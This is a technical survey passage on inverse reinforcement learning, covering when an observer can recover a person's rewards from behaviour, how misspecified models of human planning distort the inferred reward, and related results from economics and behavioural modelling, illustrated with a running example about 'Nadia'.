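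The table summarises the results. For some sources, rewards for transitions that are impossible or that nobody can reach are free as well.

| What the observer learns from unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | Potential shaping and successor redistribution |
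| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing about possible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same shaping, and the scale of the rewards |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale; at most any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero at zero |

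The result for fragments is strong, but it requires Nadia to rate the walk to the café without considering what she will do once she gets there. People may well judge a fragment by what it leads to, and the observer would then be using the wrong f.

### What this is enough for

The remaining ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. Skalse and colleagues show that most of these sources are enough to find the best policy, as long as the environment stays the same and the assumed planner is right. Neither potential shaping nor successor redistribution changes the best action in any state. An assistant that knew Nadia was Boltzmann-rational could watch her go to bed five nights in six and conclude that she should go to bed every night. It could improve on her behavior because it had a model of her mistakes, which Christiano had said was necessary.

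Noiseless comparisons are the main exception. Suppose Nadia's possible evenings are ranked by their total value, including the next day. Watching and waking rested is worth 6.5, going to bed is worth 4.5, and watching and waking tired is worth 2. If the last figure were 4.4, the ranking would be the same, but watching would be worth 0.2 × 6.5 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 4.82 on average, more than going to bed. A ranking of certain outcomes therefore doesn't determine the choice between uncertain ones. Preferences between lotteries supply the missing information, which is why Amin and Singh's experimenter used gambles.

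Combining sources can help when each one resolves an ambiguity about the reward that the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues give the example of action values and the returns of complete trajectories. Potential shaping changes action values but does not always change returns, while successor redistribution changes returns but not action values. In a single environment, however, most sources leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting behaviour from more than one environment.

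### Different discount rates and different environments

The two reward functions for Nadia's walk give the round trip the same value only at a discount rate of 0.9. At 0.5, rewards of 10 and −10 make it worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5, while rewards of 1 and 0 still make it worth 1. Someone with Nadia's tastes but less patience would therefore behave differently under the two reward functions, and an observer who saw both people could tell which function was right.

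Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for maximum-entropy agents. Suppose two agents have the same rewards but different discount rates, or face different transition probabilities. An observer can work out the reward from either agent's policy except for one unknown number per state, which is that agent's value for the state. Because the agents share the same reward, the two results must match, which gives one linear equation in the unknown values for each combination of state and action. If the discount rates or transition probabilities differ enough for these equations to have essentially one solution, the reward is known up to an added constant. In Nadia's case, if she can also stay put in either place, any two different discount rates are enough.

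Amin and Singh needed a series of chosen environments to come close to the same result, and could not determine the scale of the rewards. Two environments are typically enough here because the noise is so informative and because λ, which sets the scale, is known.

In a numerical test, Cao and colleagues generated random rewards and transitions for 10 states and 5 actions. They fitted a reward to the policy of an agent with a discount rate of 0.95, starting from six different random guesses. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy's probabilities with errors of around one in ten thousand, but they were wrong. Adding the policy of a second agent, with a discount rate of 0.25, brought every run close to the true rewards apart from a constant, and the errors shrank by a factor of about ten.

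Those two discount rates are very far apart. Real observers estimate policies from limited data, and Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may magnify the errors in those estimates. An observer would probably learn little more from two people with discount rates of 0.95 and 0.94 than from one. The observer must also know both rates, and people don't state theirs. For example, one of the rival explanations of Nadia's evenings was that her discount rate was 0.3 rather than 0.9.

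### When one environment is enough

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues found a case in which the reward can be identified from behavior in a single environment. Their agent is a maximum-entropy planner with a known deadline, its actions have deterministic outcomes, and its rewards do not change over time. The deadline makes this possible because the observer can see what the agent does when there is little future left to consider.

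Suppose Nadia is at the café with one step to go, and can stay or walk home. With the original rewards, both are worth 0, so she chooses each half of the time. With the shaped rewards, staying is worth −1 and walking home is worth −10, so if λ is 1 she stays more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Potential shaping moves reward between the present and the future, so it doesn't preserve her behaviour when there is no later step to make up the difference.

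A deadline does not help identify the reward if the agent has no choice about where it ends up. Suppose Nadia must always walk from her flat to one of several cafés and then back, and can never stay put. After any even number of steps, she is at home. Adding 9 to the reward for every walk out and subtracting 10 from the reward for every walk back changes the value of all her possible trajectories by the same amount, so it does not affect her choices.

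In general, whether the reward can be identified depends on the lengths of the loops an agent can follow. If every loop has a length divisible by the same number greater than 1, the environment is *periodic*. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, a long enough deadline makes the reward identifiable up to a constant exactly when the environment is not periodic. A single state where the agent can stay put meets this condition, because it creates a loop of length 1. They therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse likes should build a maze in which the mouse can remain still. They also provide a test of whether an environment meets the condition, which takes time proportional to the number of connections between state-action pairs.

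Randomness in the environment can make the reward impossible to recover, even when the planner is known. In one example, the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. One state may be worth 10 more than all the others, but the agent has no way to reach it more often, so it acts at random and its behavior reveals nothing about the reward. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to environments with randomness. Their result holds if, for example, the agent has enough sufficiently different actions in each state. With as many independent actions as possible next states, the agent can express a preference between any of those states.

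### Extensions in 2026

The results so far mostly concern finite environments and unlimited data. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the identifiability results for maximum-entropy agents to general spaces of states and actions, which can include continuous positions and speeds. They also show that, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve the error. Their measure of error largely discounts combinations of features that barely affect behaviour. More data therefore improves the estimate only up to the limit that the identifiability theorems describe.

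The environment can also include other people. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) consider a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it with entropy-related noise of a known size. In their main application, a ranger wants to know what a poacher is after.

Suppose the ranger patrols a site half of the time. A poacher who gets 4 there when the ranger is away and 0 when the ranger is present expects 2. A poacher who doesn't care about rangers and gets 2 either way also expects 2. The two respond identically to this patrol schedule. But if the ranger starts guarding the site all the time, the first poacher expects 0 and the second still expects 2.

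Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, observing the response to one fixed policy is not enough, however many observations the leader collects. No method can then guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's loss will fall below a certain positive amount. Their own method varies the leader's policy to make the responses more informative. Its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K after K interactions, and they prove that no method can do substantially better as K grows. As in Amin and Singh's work, varying the conditions yields more information, but here the experimenter is one of the players.

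### The same problem in economics

Economists had much of this theory before machine learning researchers worked it out. In research on *dynamic discrete choice*, they infer people's rewards from a series of decisions. A well-known 1987 study by John Rust, for example, looked at decisions about when to replace bus engines. In these economists' model, each option has a regular reward plus a random amount that the person knows and the economist does not. The person always picks the best option, taking the random amount into account.

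*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this model is the same as maximum-entropy IRL if the random extras follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, with matching scale. The same rewards and discount rate then lead to the same choice probabilities in both, so no record of behaviour can distinguish them.

Because of this equivalence, an observer can know the exact formula for a person's choices and still not know which of them are errors. Take the evenings on which Nadia goes to bed five times in six, with values of 4.5 for bed and 2.9 for watching another episode, and ignore any later decisions. If watching on the sixth night is a slip, she loses 1.6 that night, and an assistant that always turned the television off would leave her better off by about 0.27 a night on average. If she instead watches because something the observer cannot see has made the episode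 worth it, the same assistant would leave her worse off by about 0.18 a night. Both readings give exactly the same formula for her choices.

The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar answered the main identification question in 2002. As Kang presents it, they proved that, for given transitions and a given discount rate, two reward functions produce the same choices exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for maximum-entropy agents in 2021.

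Magnac and Thesmar also showed how to remove the ambiguity. Suppose the observer knows the reward of one action in every state, which Kang calls the *anchor action*, and suppose that reward is 0. With a λ of 1, the proof goes as follows:

1. In each state, the logarithms of the choice probabilities give the difference in value between every action and the anchor.
2. Because the anchor has no immediate reward, the value V of each state must satisfy V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s), where s′ is the state that follows the anchor. These equations have exactly one solution.
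3. The state values and the differences from the first step give the value of every action. Subtracting the discounted value of what follows leaves its reward.

In the example of Nadia's walks, staying put could be the anchor. The original rewards assign 0 to staying at the café and the shaped rewards assign −1, so an observer who knows that staying is worth 0 can reject the shaped rewards.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, because for any such policy there is a reward function with zeros in the right places that fits it. This is correct as a claim about behaviour, but if Nadia's true reward for staying at the café is −1 per step, an observer who sets it to 0 will recover rewards of 1 and 0 when the true ones are 10 and −10. A bus company's accounts show what a new engine costs. To set the anchor correctly for a person's evenings, someone would have to find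 out what one option is worth to her in every situation, which her choices alone cannot show.

Some machine learning researchers have tried to learn the split between reward and potential from data. In *adversarial IRL*, one network is trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's, while the learner is trained to become indistinguishable from the expert. The first network has separate parts for the reward and the potential. According to Kang, the method recovers the true reward only if four conditions hold: the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its ideal end point exactly. Otherwise the potential remains ambiguous. Even in the ideal case, the first network directly learns log π, the smooth version of R_π.

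### Where these results came from

The question is older than IRL. Cao and colleagues begin their history of it with Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the costs a controller was minimising could be recovered from its optimal behaviour. They also cite the economists Thomas Sargent, who studied the demand for labour in 1978, and Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change what they do when the rules change. Predicting their response requires knowing what they want.

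Kim, Shiragur and colleagues say that dynamic discrete choice is a problem equivalent to IRL. They cite Rust's 1994 survey and add that this work is not widely known among IRL researchers. Cao and colleagues cite neither Rust nor Magnac and Thesmar. The two groups worked at about the same time, and the second version of the theory for agents with deadlines appeared as an extension of the first.

Both groups start from Ng and Russell's discovery that many rewards fit the same optimal policy, and ask how much more an observer can learn if the agent is noisy in a known way. Neither cites Armstrong and Mindermann or relies on their no-free-lunch theorem.

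Skalse and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann once, together with Shah and colleagues, for the idea that an IRL algorithm works by inverting a model of how the person plans. They use Armstrong and Mindermann's separation of planner and reward but not their theorems. In discussing economics, they cite Rust's survey and later studies of identification. Their general approach, which comes from the economist Charles Manski, is to describe what the data leaves open instead of adding assumptions until one answer remains.

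Skalse and Abate discuss the impossibility result in their later paper. They describe it as a theoretical analysis of learning the reward and the behavioural model together from a single stream of data. They accept that this always allows degenerate solutions, and do not try to overcome the result. They expect every model of human planning to be at least slightly wrong, and ask how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes useless.

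## How wrong the assumed planner may be

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that a slightly wrong model of how a person chooses can lead to badly wrong conclusions about what the person wants. *Misspecification* is any difference between the behavioural model an observer assumes and the way the person actually chooses.

An observer can be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose the canteen has sold out of cake by the time Nadia arrives, so she takes salad. An observer who thinks cake was available concludes that she prefers salad, and becomes more confident of this after watching her arrive late for another month. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, showed that some errors of this kind are catastrophic.

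An observer can also be wrong about what the person knows. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes they knew it was closed, they seem to have wanted a walk. Similarly, if the observer assumes perfect memory, someone who keeps forgetting their passwords seems to intend to reset them.

Steinhardt and Evans also ran IRL on a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task. Doing it lowers her utility by 1, and she later gets a reward, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last day. Under a model in which she was optimal apart from random noise, six days of waiting led to high confidence that she didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate went back to roughly where it had started,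 because that model could fit the whole record only by treating her behaviour as very noisy. A second model, which allowed for a tendency to put things off, never led to the confident conclusion that she didn't care.

Long-term plans make this worse. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring work predicts 99 per cent of their days correctly. The true theory could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the plan works would bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. An algorithm that maximises accuracy would then choose the wrong theory, which would fail badly if a shortcut to the goal appeared.

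Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that someone who understood the goal would also predict finer details, such as how the person goes about the work. They answer that better theories don't always make better predictions. Linguists think sentences have a tree structure, yet language models that ignored this structure had predicted words better than models that used it. One comparison from another field is weak evidence about people, but it shows that a theory can be right about structure and still predict less accurately than a model that ignores it.

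### When an error does no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced such examples with exact conditions. Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes, and let g be the way the person really turns rewards into behaviour. If the person's true reward function is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The observer's model is robust to the error if four conditions hold:

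1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. Whatever the observer infers is therefore as good as the truth.
2. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too. Without this condition, the observer might see behaviour that the assumed model treats as impossible, and different algorithms would react to that in different ways.
3. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. The observer would therefore have succeeded if the model had been right, which excludes cases where the person's errors happen to avoid the model's blind spots.
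4. f and g are different, since otherwise there is no error to tolerate.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires only that they have the same optimal policies. The stronger one also requires them to rank all other policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters when an assistant can't bring about the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

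These conditions lead to a simple test. If f meets the third condition, it is robust to g exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad\text{for every } R,$$

where t replaces each reward function with an equivalent one, and f and g differ. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the assumed model predicts for someone with different but equivalent rewards. To see why, take any reward function R. By the second condition, some R′ satisfies f(R′) = g(R), and by the first, R′ is equivalent to R, so we can let t(R) be R′. Conversely, if f(R₁) = g(R₂) = f(t(R₂)), the third condition makes R₁ equivalent to t(R₂), and therefore to R₂.

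### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate applied this test to the three models that most IRL methods use.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely ones in every state | Only a wrong noise parameter |
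| Maximum-entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong noise parameter |

An observer who assumes perfect optimality takes everything Nadia does to be the best available action. If she goes to bed on 29 nights and watches another episode on the thirtieth, the observer must conclude that going to bed and watching another episode are equally good. Each pattern of best actions belongs to exactly one class of equivalent rewards, so any deviation that changes the pattern leads the observer to infer the wrong class.

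The Boltzmann model can be much further from how Nadia actually chooses and still lead to good advice. An observer who uses it always takes her most frequent action in each state to be the best one, so an assistant that acts on the inferred reward in the same environment will recommend that action. The advice is right if her most frequent action is always one of the best, whether she chooses it 51 per cent of the time or 99.

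Getting the whole order right is harder. Suppose Nadia can also read a book in the evening, which is better for her than watching the episode but worse than going to bed. If she goes to bed on 60 per cent of nights, watches on 30 per cent and reads on 10 per cent, the observer correctly infers that bed is best but wrongly ranks the episode above the book. An assistant that uses this ranking and can't persuade her to go to bed will turn on the television when a book would have been better.

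A wrong noise parameter is the only error that never changes the order, because it stretches or shrinks every gap in value by the same factor. This holds only if the true parameter is the same in every state. If Nadia is careful about money and careless at bedtime, a single parameter can't describe her, and the observer may misjudge how her financial choices compare with her evenings.

Maximum-entropy agents don't fit the condition about favourite actions. Because they value having varied options later, the action they take most often may be slightly worse than another but leave more choices open.

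Skalse and Abate also argue that other smooth models will resemble these. Suppose a person's behaviour changes smoothly with their rewards but stays the same when all the rewards are halved. We could then keep halving the rewards until they were almost zero without changing the behaviour, so the person would have to act as if all their rewards were zero, whatever they really were. A useful smooth model must respond to the scale of the rewards, so we can naturally expect it to tolerate an error in that scale.

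The Boltzmann model fails when a systematic error makes a worse action the most likely choice, as when Nadia consistently overlooks the next morning. An assistant using the model can correct for her occasional lapses, but it will mistake her habitual ones for preferences.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong odds

An observer can know exactly how a person plans and still infer a reward that fails in a different setting. In the earlier café example, Nadia's true rewards are 1 for the walk there and 0 for the walk back. Suppose she can also take a train from her flat to her sister's, which is worth 2 and ends the example. At a discount rate of 0.9, walking back and forth for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so she never takes the train. The shaped rewards of 10 and −10 fit her behaviour equally well, so the observer might settle on them.

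Suppose an assistant uses the inferred reward to plan for someone with Nadia's tastes and a discount rate of 0.5. By the true rewards, walking back and forth for ever is worth only 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.3, so this person should take the train. By the shaped rewards, a single round trip is worth 5, already more than the train, so the assistant will recommend walking for ever.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any two different discount rates, unless actions never affect the next state. The behavioural model only has to predict the same behaviour after potential shaping, as all three standard models do.

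The same freedom makes a wrong assumption about the discount rate dangerous even if nothing changes afterwards. Suppose two people both discount at 0.5, but one has rewards of 1 and 0 for the two walks and the other has rewards of 6 and −10. The round trip is worth 1 to both, and they behave identically, so an observer who wrongly assumes a rate of 0.9 will draw the same conclusion about both. But at 0.9 the round trip is worth 1 to the first person and 6 − 9 = −3 to the second, so an assistant that plans at 0.9 must be wrong about at least one of them.

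Planning at the true rate of 0.5 doesn't solve this. The observer still assumes a rate of 0.9, so every reward it might infer has shaped versions that fit the behaviour equally well but lead to different plans at 0.5. Because the true and assumed rates differ, any rate the assistant uses will differ from at least one of them, and either difference is enough to remove the guarantee.

Wrong odds cause the same problem through successor redistribution. When Nadia has a 0.2 chance of waking rested after an episode, a reward of 2 for watching looks the same as a reward of 10 if she wakes rested and 0 if she wakes tired. Suppose new curtains raise the chance to 0.4. Under the true reward, watching is now worth 2 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = 3.8, still less than the 4.5 for going to bed. Under the other reward, it is worth 4 + 1.8 = 5.8, so an assistant that had settled on that reward would turn on the television.

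When the odds change, two reward functions that fit the same behaviour can even imply opposite preferences. In an example by Skalse and Abate, someone on slippery ground who tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so behaviour on slippery ground doesn't distinguish them. On dry ground, where people go exactly where they aim, the first rewards going right and the second penalises it.

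Viano and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of error in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* and proposed an algorithm intended to handle it better. Skalse and Abate were surprised by their result about the discount rate, since researchers often choose the rate fairly arbitrarily. In 2023, they still thought that a nearly correct rate or nearly correct odds would "presumably" lead to similar optimal policies. Checking this required a way to measure how different two reward functions are.

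### The distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward function from another doesn't give a useful measure of how much the preferences differ. Multiplying all of Nadia's rewards by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously without affecting what she should do. Changing a reward from 0.001 to −0.001 barely changes the number but reverses the preference.

Skalse and Abate instead use a family of measures called *STARC metrics*, short for "standardised reward comparison". Their standard version has three steps. First, replace each reward function R with c(R), the smallest reward function that differs from it only by potential shaping and successor redistribution. Then divide c(R) by its length, which removes the scale. Finally, take half the ordinary distance between the results:

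$$d(R_1, R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

If c(R) is zero, it stays zero. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Leaving aside rewards that make every policy equally good, the distance is 1 when the two rankings are opposite.

Suppose the canteen serves cake, salad and soup, worth 3, 2 and 1 to Nadia. With only one state, potential shaping adds a constant, so the first step subtracts the average and leaves 1, 0 and −1. The distance is 1 if an observer infers 1, 2 and 3, and 0.5 if the observer swaps only the values of cake and salad. An assistant acting on that second mistake would order salad, and Nadia would lose 1 out of a possible 2 at every lunch.

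This distance limits how much harm can come from relying on an inferred reward. Suppose an assistant switches to a policy that is at least as good under the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the loss in true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. They also prove that some such switch loses at least another constant times the distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small exactly when the distance is small, and any other measure with both bounds agrees with this one up to constant factors.

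Using this distance, they found that their earlier guess was wrong. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, no model that is unaffected by potential shaping can guarantee a distance below 0.5. Likewise, however close the assumed odds are to the true ones, no model that is unaffected by successor redistribution can guarantee a distance below 0.5. If the learned reward will be used with a new discount rate or new odds, any observed policy is compatible with rewards that are as far apart as the scale allows.

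These results hold even for tiny errors because the potentials can be as large as we like. Suppose the café has a potential of X and the shaping uses a discount rate of 0.9. At a rate of 0.89, the shaping changes the value of the round trip by 0.9X − 0.89X = 0.01X. This is only 0.1 if X is 10, but it is 10,000 if X is a million, and the original rewards then hardly matter.

### Small differences in behaviour

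Even if an observer assumes the right discount rate and outcome probabilities, a person's choices might differ slightly from the model's predictions in every situation. Estimating a policy from limited data causes the same kind of difference. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust to all sufficiently small differences of this kind if and only if very different rewards always lead to noticeably different behaviour.

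No continuous model meets this condition. Suppose cake is worth 0.001 to Nadia and salad is worth −0.001. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a noise parameter of 1, she takes cake 50.05 per cent of the time. If the rewards were swapped, she would take it 49.95 per cent of the time. A change of a tenth of a percentage point in how often she takes cake would therefore reverse the inferred preference, and an observer would need to see about four million lunches to be reasonably confident which she prefers.

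Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof depends on rewards close to zero, which are probably rare. But requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not remove the problem, because adding the same large shaping term to two tiny, opposite rewards makes both as large as required while the behaviour they produce stays almost the same.

This is correct, but the example is less worrying than the distance of 1 makes it seem. Nadia loses at most 0.002 per lunch, because the shaping term makes the numbers larger without making her care more about what she eats. The distance removes scale, so this mistake scores the same as feeding her something she detests. Requiring c(R) to have a minimum size would exclude these examples, but it would mean assuming that something is at stake.

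### A more hopeful result

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives conditions under which a more accurate model of the human leads to a more accurate inferred reward. The paper describes a reward function by a list of parameters θ. The observer picks the parameters that make the observed actions most likely under the assumed model, and the error is the squared distance between these and the true parameters.

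The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how wrong the model is. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability, averaged over what the person really does. It is zero when the probabilities agree.

Their first theorem shows that an almost correct model can still lead to very wrong inferences. Suppose actions are continuous, like positions on a heating dial, and an observer has recorded a few of Nadia's settings. For any assumed model and any record, Nadia's policy could be as close to the model as we like, in every state and for every reward, while her true parameters are very far from the inferred ones, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof changes her policy at exactly the recorded settings, making each one her most likely choice. Each change is a narrow spike containing almost no probability, so her policy overall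 hardly changes.

Hong and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to happen in practice, because real people don't have biases at exactly the points that someone happened to record. Their main theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the true and assumed policies are *strongly log-concave*. Roughly, a graph of the logarithm of each action's probability against the reward parameters must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Then

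$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right].$$

Here θ̃ and θ* are the inferred and true parameters, and π̃ and π* are the assumed and true policies for the true reward. The left-hand side averages over possible records, and the right-hand side over the states the person visits. Halving the average divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error.

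The error bound depends heavily on the constant c. Let θ be how much more Nadia values going to bed than watching the episode. Suppose the observer assumes the Boltzmann model and her real policy curves at least as much as that model. If θ must lie between −2.2 and 2.2, then c is 0.09 and the squared error is at most about 22 times the divergence. If θ can be anywhere between −5 and 5, the factor rises to about 300.

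Suppose the true θ is 1.6, but Nadia watches nine nights in ten. The divergence is then about 1.3, and the theorem limits the error to 5.4. Since θ must lie between −2.2 and 2.2, the error can't exceed 4.4 anyway, so the limit rules nothing out. The theorem guarantees that the inferred θ has the right sign only if the divergence is below about 0.11, which means that Nadia goes to bed on at least 63 per cent of nights. Skalse and Abate's condition is only that she goes to bed on more than half of nights. Under both results, inference in this case still works when her errors are moderate and fails when the mistake is her usual choice.

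Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of Hong and colleagues. The first is that ordinary distance between rewards is a poor measure, for the reasons that led to STARC. Hong and colleagues had conceded part of this and suggested better measures for later work. They compared parameters because some environments magnify even small disagreements, so an observer who doesn't know where the reward will be used can't bound the loss from using it.

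The second criticism is that Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. They call this assumption "rather strong", but treat identifiability as a separate issue from misspecification. The two issues are hard to separate when the discount rate is wrong, because the ambiguity from potential shaping allows a small error in the rate to cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues apply their bound to short-sightedness and false beliefs about the odds, which are close to the errors that Skalse and Abate find intolerable. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues assume that this ambiguity is absent.

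The third criticism is that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds. Their intuition for the condition is that raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. They also give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, but report that many natural biases in their experiments satisfied it.

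Those experiments used small gridworlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. In simulations with various biases, small divergences did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The same was true of a bias that Hong and colleagues derived from real people's play. This is evidence that the dial example is unusual, but the experiments don't show how many real biases are small in this sense.

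### Whether the worst cases are ordinary

Real algorithms favour some of the rewards that fit over others, such as small or simple ones. This preference is their *inductive bias*. Skalse and Abate show in an appendix that under their exact definitions of equivalence, this bias doesn't affect which errors a model tolerates. If two rewards that aren't equivalent lead to the same behaviour, the algorithm gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about at least one. When they instead measure the distance between rewards, choosing a candidate in the middle can at best halve the worst error that ambiguity causes.

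Knowing that the person's true reward is ordinary doesn't help by itself, because when the discount rate or the odds are changed, every true reward has some very different reward that fits the same behaviour.

Limiting both the true reward and the inferred one can help. Successor redistribution can't occur if both depend only on the state and the action, and potential shaping can't occur if each rewards only a single transition. Skalse and Abate warn that this works only if the true reward is within the limits, and that wrong odds can still do harm when rewards depend on states and actions. They conclude that the overall picture is "mostly unchanged".

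That conclusion seems too pessimistic about small errors. If the discount rate is 0.89 instead of 0.9, changing the value of Nadia's round trip by 10 requires a potential of 1,000. Her rewards would then be 901 for walking to the café and −1,000 for walking home. These rewards are implausible, and an algorithm that penalised large rewards would not infer them. An anchor action with a known reward would help even more, because a small enough error in the assumed discount rate would then cause only a small error in the inferred rewards, although small errors grow quickly when the rate is close to 1.

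Skalse and Abate's framework allows for probabilistic guarantees. Suppose the true reward has a 95 per cent chance of being in some set, and the algorithm picks a reward from that set whenever one fits the person's behaviour. Any guarantee that holds within the set then holds with at least 95 per cent probability. Skalse and Abate leave the detailed analysis to later work. The observer would still have to justify the choice of set using something other than the person's behaviour.

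The condition about favourite actions is different, because it can be violated without extreme numbers. Nadia's rewards for the episode and the next morning are modest, and her mistake is common. Limiting the size of her rewards would not stop the observer from concluding that she prefers the episode.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much such mistakes matter on average. They simulated people with different kinds of irrationality in randomly generated environments and in a driving environment. One observer knew which kind of irrationality each person had, and another always assumed everyone was Boltzmann-rational. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. In one gridworld, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to the reward at the bottom because it is the only one they can see. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality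 infers that this reward can't be much smaller than the one at the top, which the person never considered.

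## Writing known biases and false beliefs into the model

An observer who knew that the person in that gridworld looks only four steps ahead would not have made this mistake. Psychologists and economists have described many systematic errors of this kind. An observer can write these errors into the planner and infer only the rewards and the strength of each error, instead of assuming that the person plans well or learning the planner from data.

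### Taste or temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting* into the model. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, the person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, which is worth 55 to them now. But 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 3.2, and 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.4, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they take the 100 dollars instead. A person with an ordinary discount rate never reverses their choice in this way, because every day of delay reduces a reward by the same factor.

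As in the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues, a naive discounter doesn't foresee the change of mind and a sophisticated one does. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with people walking to lunch on a small map. In a version with invented numbers, a doughnut is worth 10 to Nadia when she eats it and −8 one step later. A meal at the vegetarian café is worth 0 when she eats it and 12 one step later. One branch of the doughnut shop is two steps from where she starts. The café is five steps away in another direction, and the road to it passes a second branch after three steps.

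With a k of 1, the café is worth 12/7, about 1.7, when Nadia sets out. The nearer branch is worth 10/3 − 8/4, about 1.3, and the farther branch 0.9, so she heads for the café. But at the door of the farther branch, a doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café only 12/4 = 3, so a naive Nadia goes in. A sophisticated Nadia would have avoided that road, even if the alternative took one step more, because the café would still have been worth 12/8 = 1.5 at the start, more than either branch.

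Liking doughnuts best doesn't by itself explain why she took an extra step to eat one at the second branch instead of the nearer one. She may have been heading for the café and given in, or she may have chosen at random, preferred the second branch, or not known that the first was open. If she was naive and the other numbers are right, the café meal must be worth between 9.3 and 24 to her. Below that range she wouldn't have set out for it, and above it she wouldn't have given in.

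Evans and colleagues wrote a program that does this reasoning for every combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of discounter on a grid. It starts by treating the values of each quantity as equally likely, then updates the probability of each combination based on how well it predicts the observed walk. When several explanations fit, it keeps them all. For example, someone who took a long route that ends at the café may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or may have been going to a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

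The program can also infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. Given a person who ate doughnuts at two lunches and took the long route to the café at a third, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to their preferring the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and can explain the third lunch only as noise.

### Checking the model against human judges

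Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of people who saw the same maps. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two walks and gave the highest ratings to those that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. But they had already seen two lunches that suggested a preference for the café, so the experiment tested whether they recognised temptation more than whether they could infer the preference.

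In the second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that help. The program and the people agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. The program ranked temptation lower because temptation produces these walks only within a narrow range of utilities.

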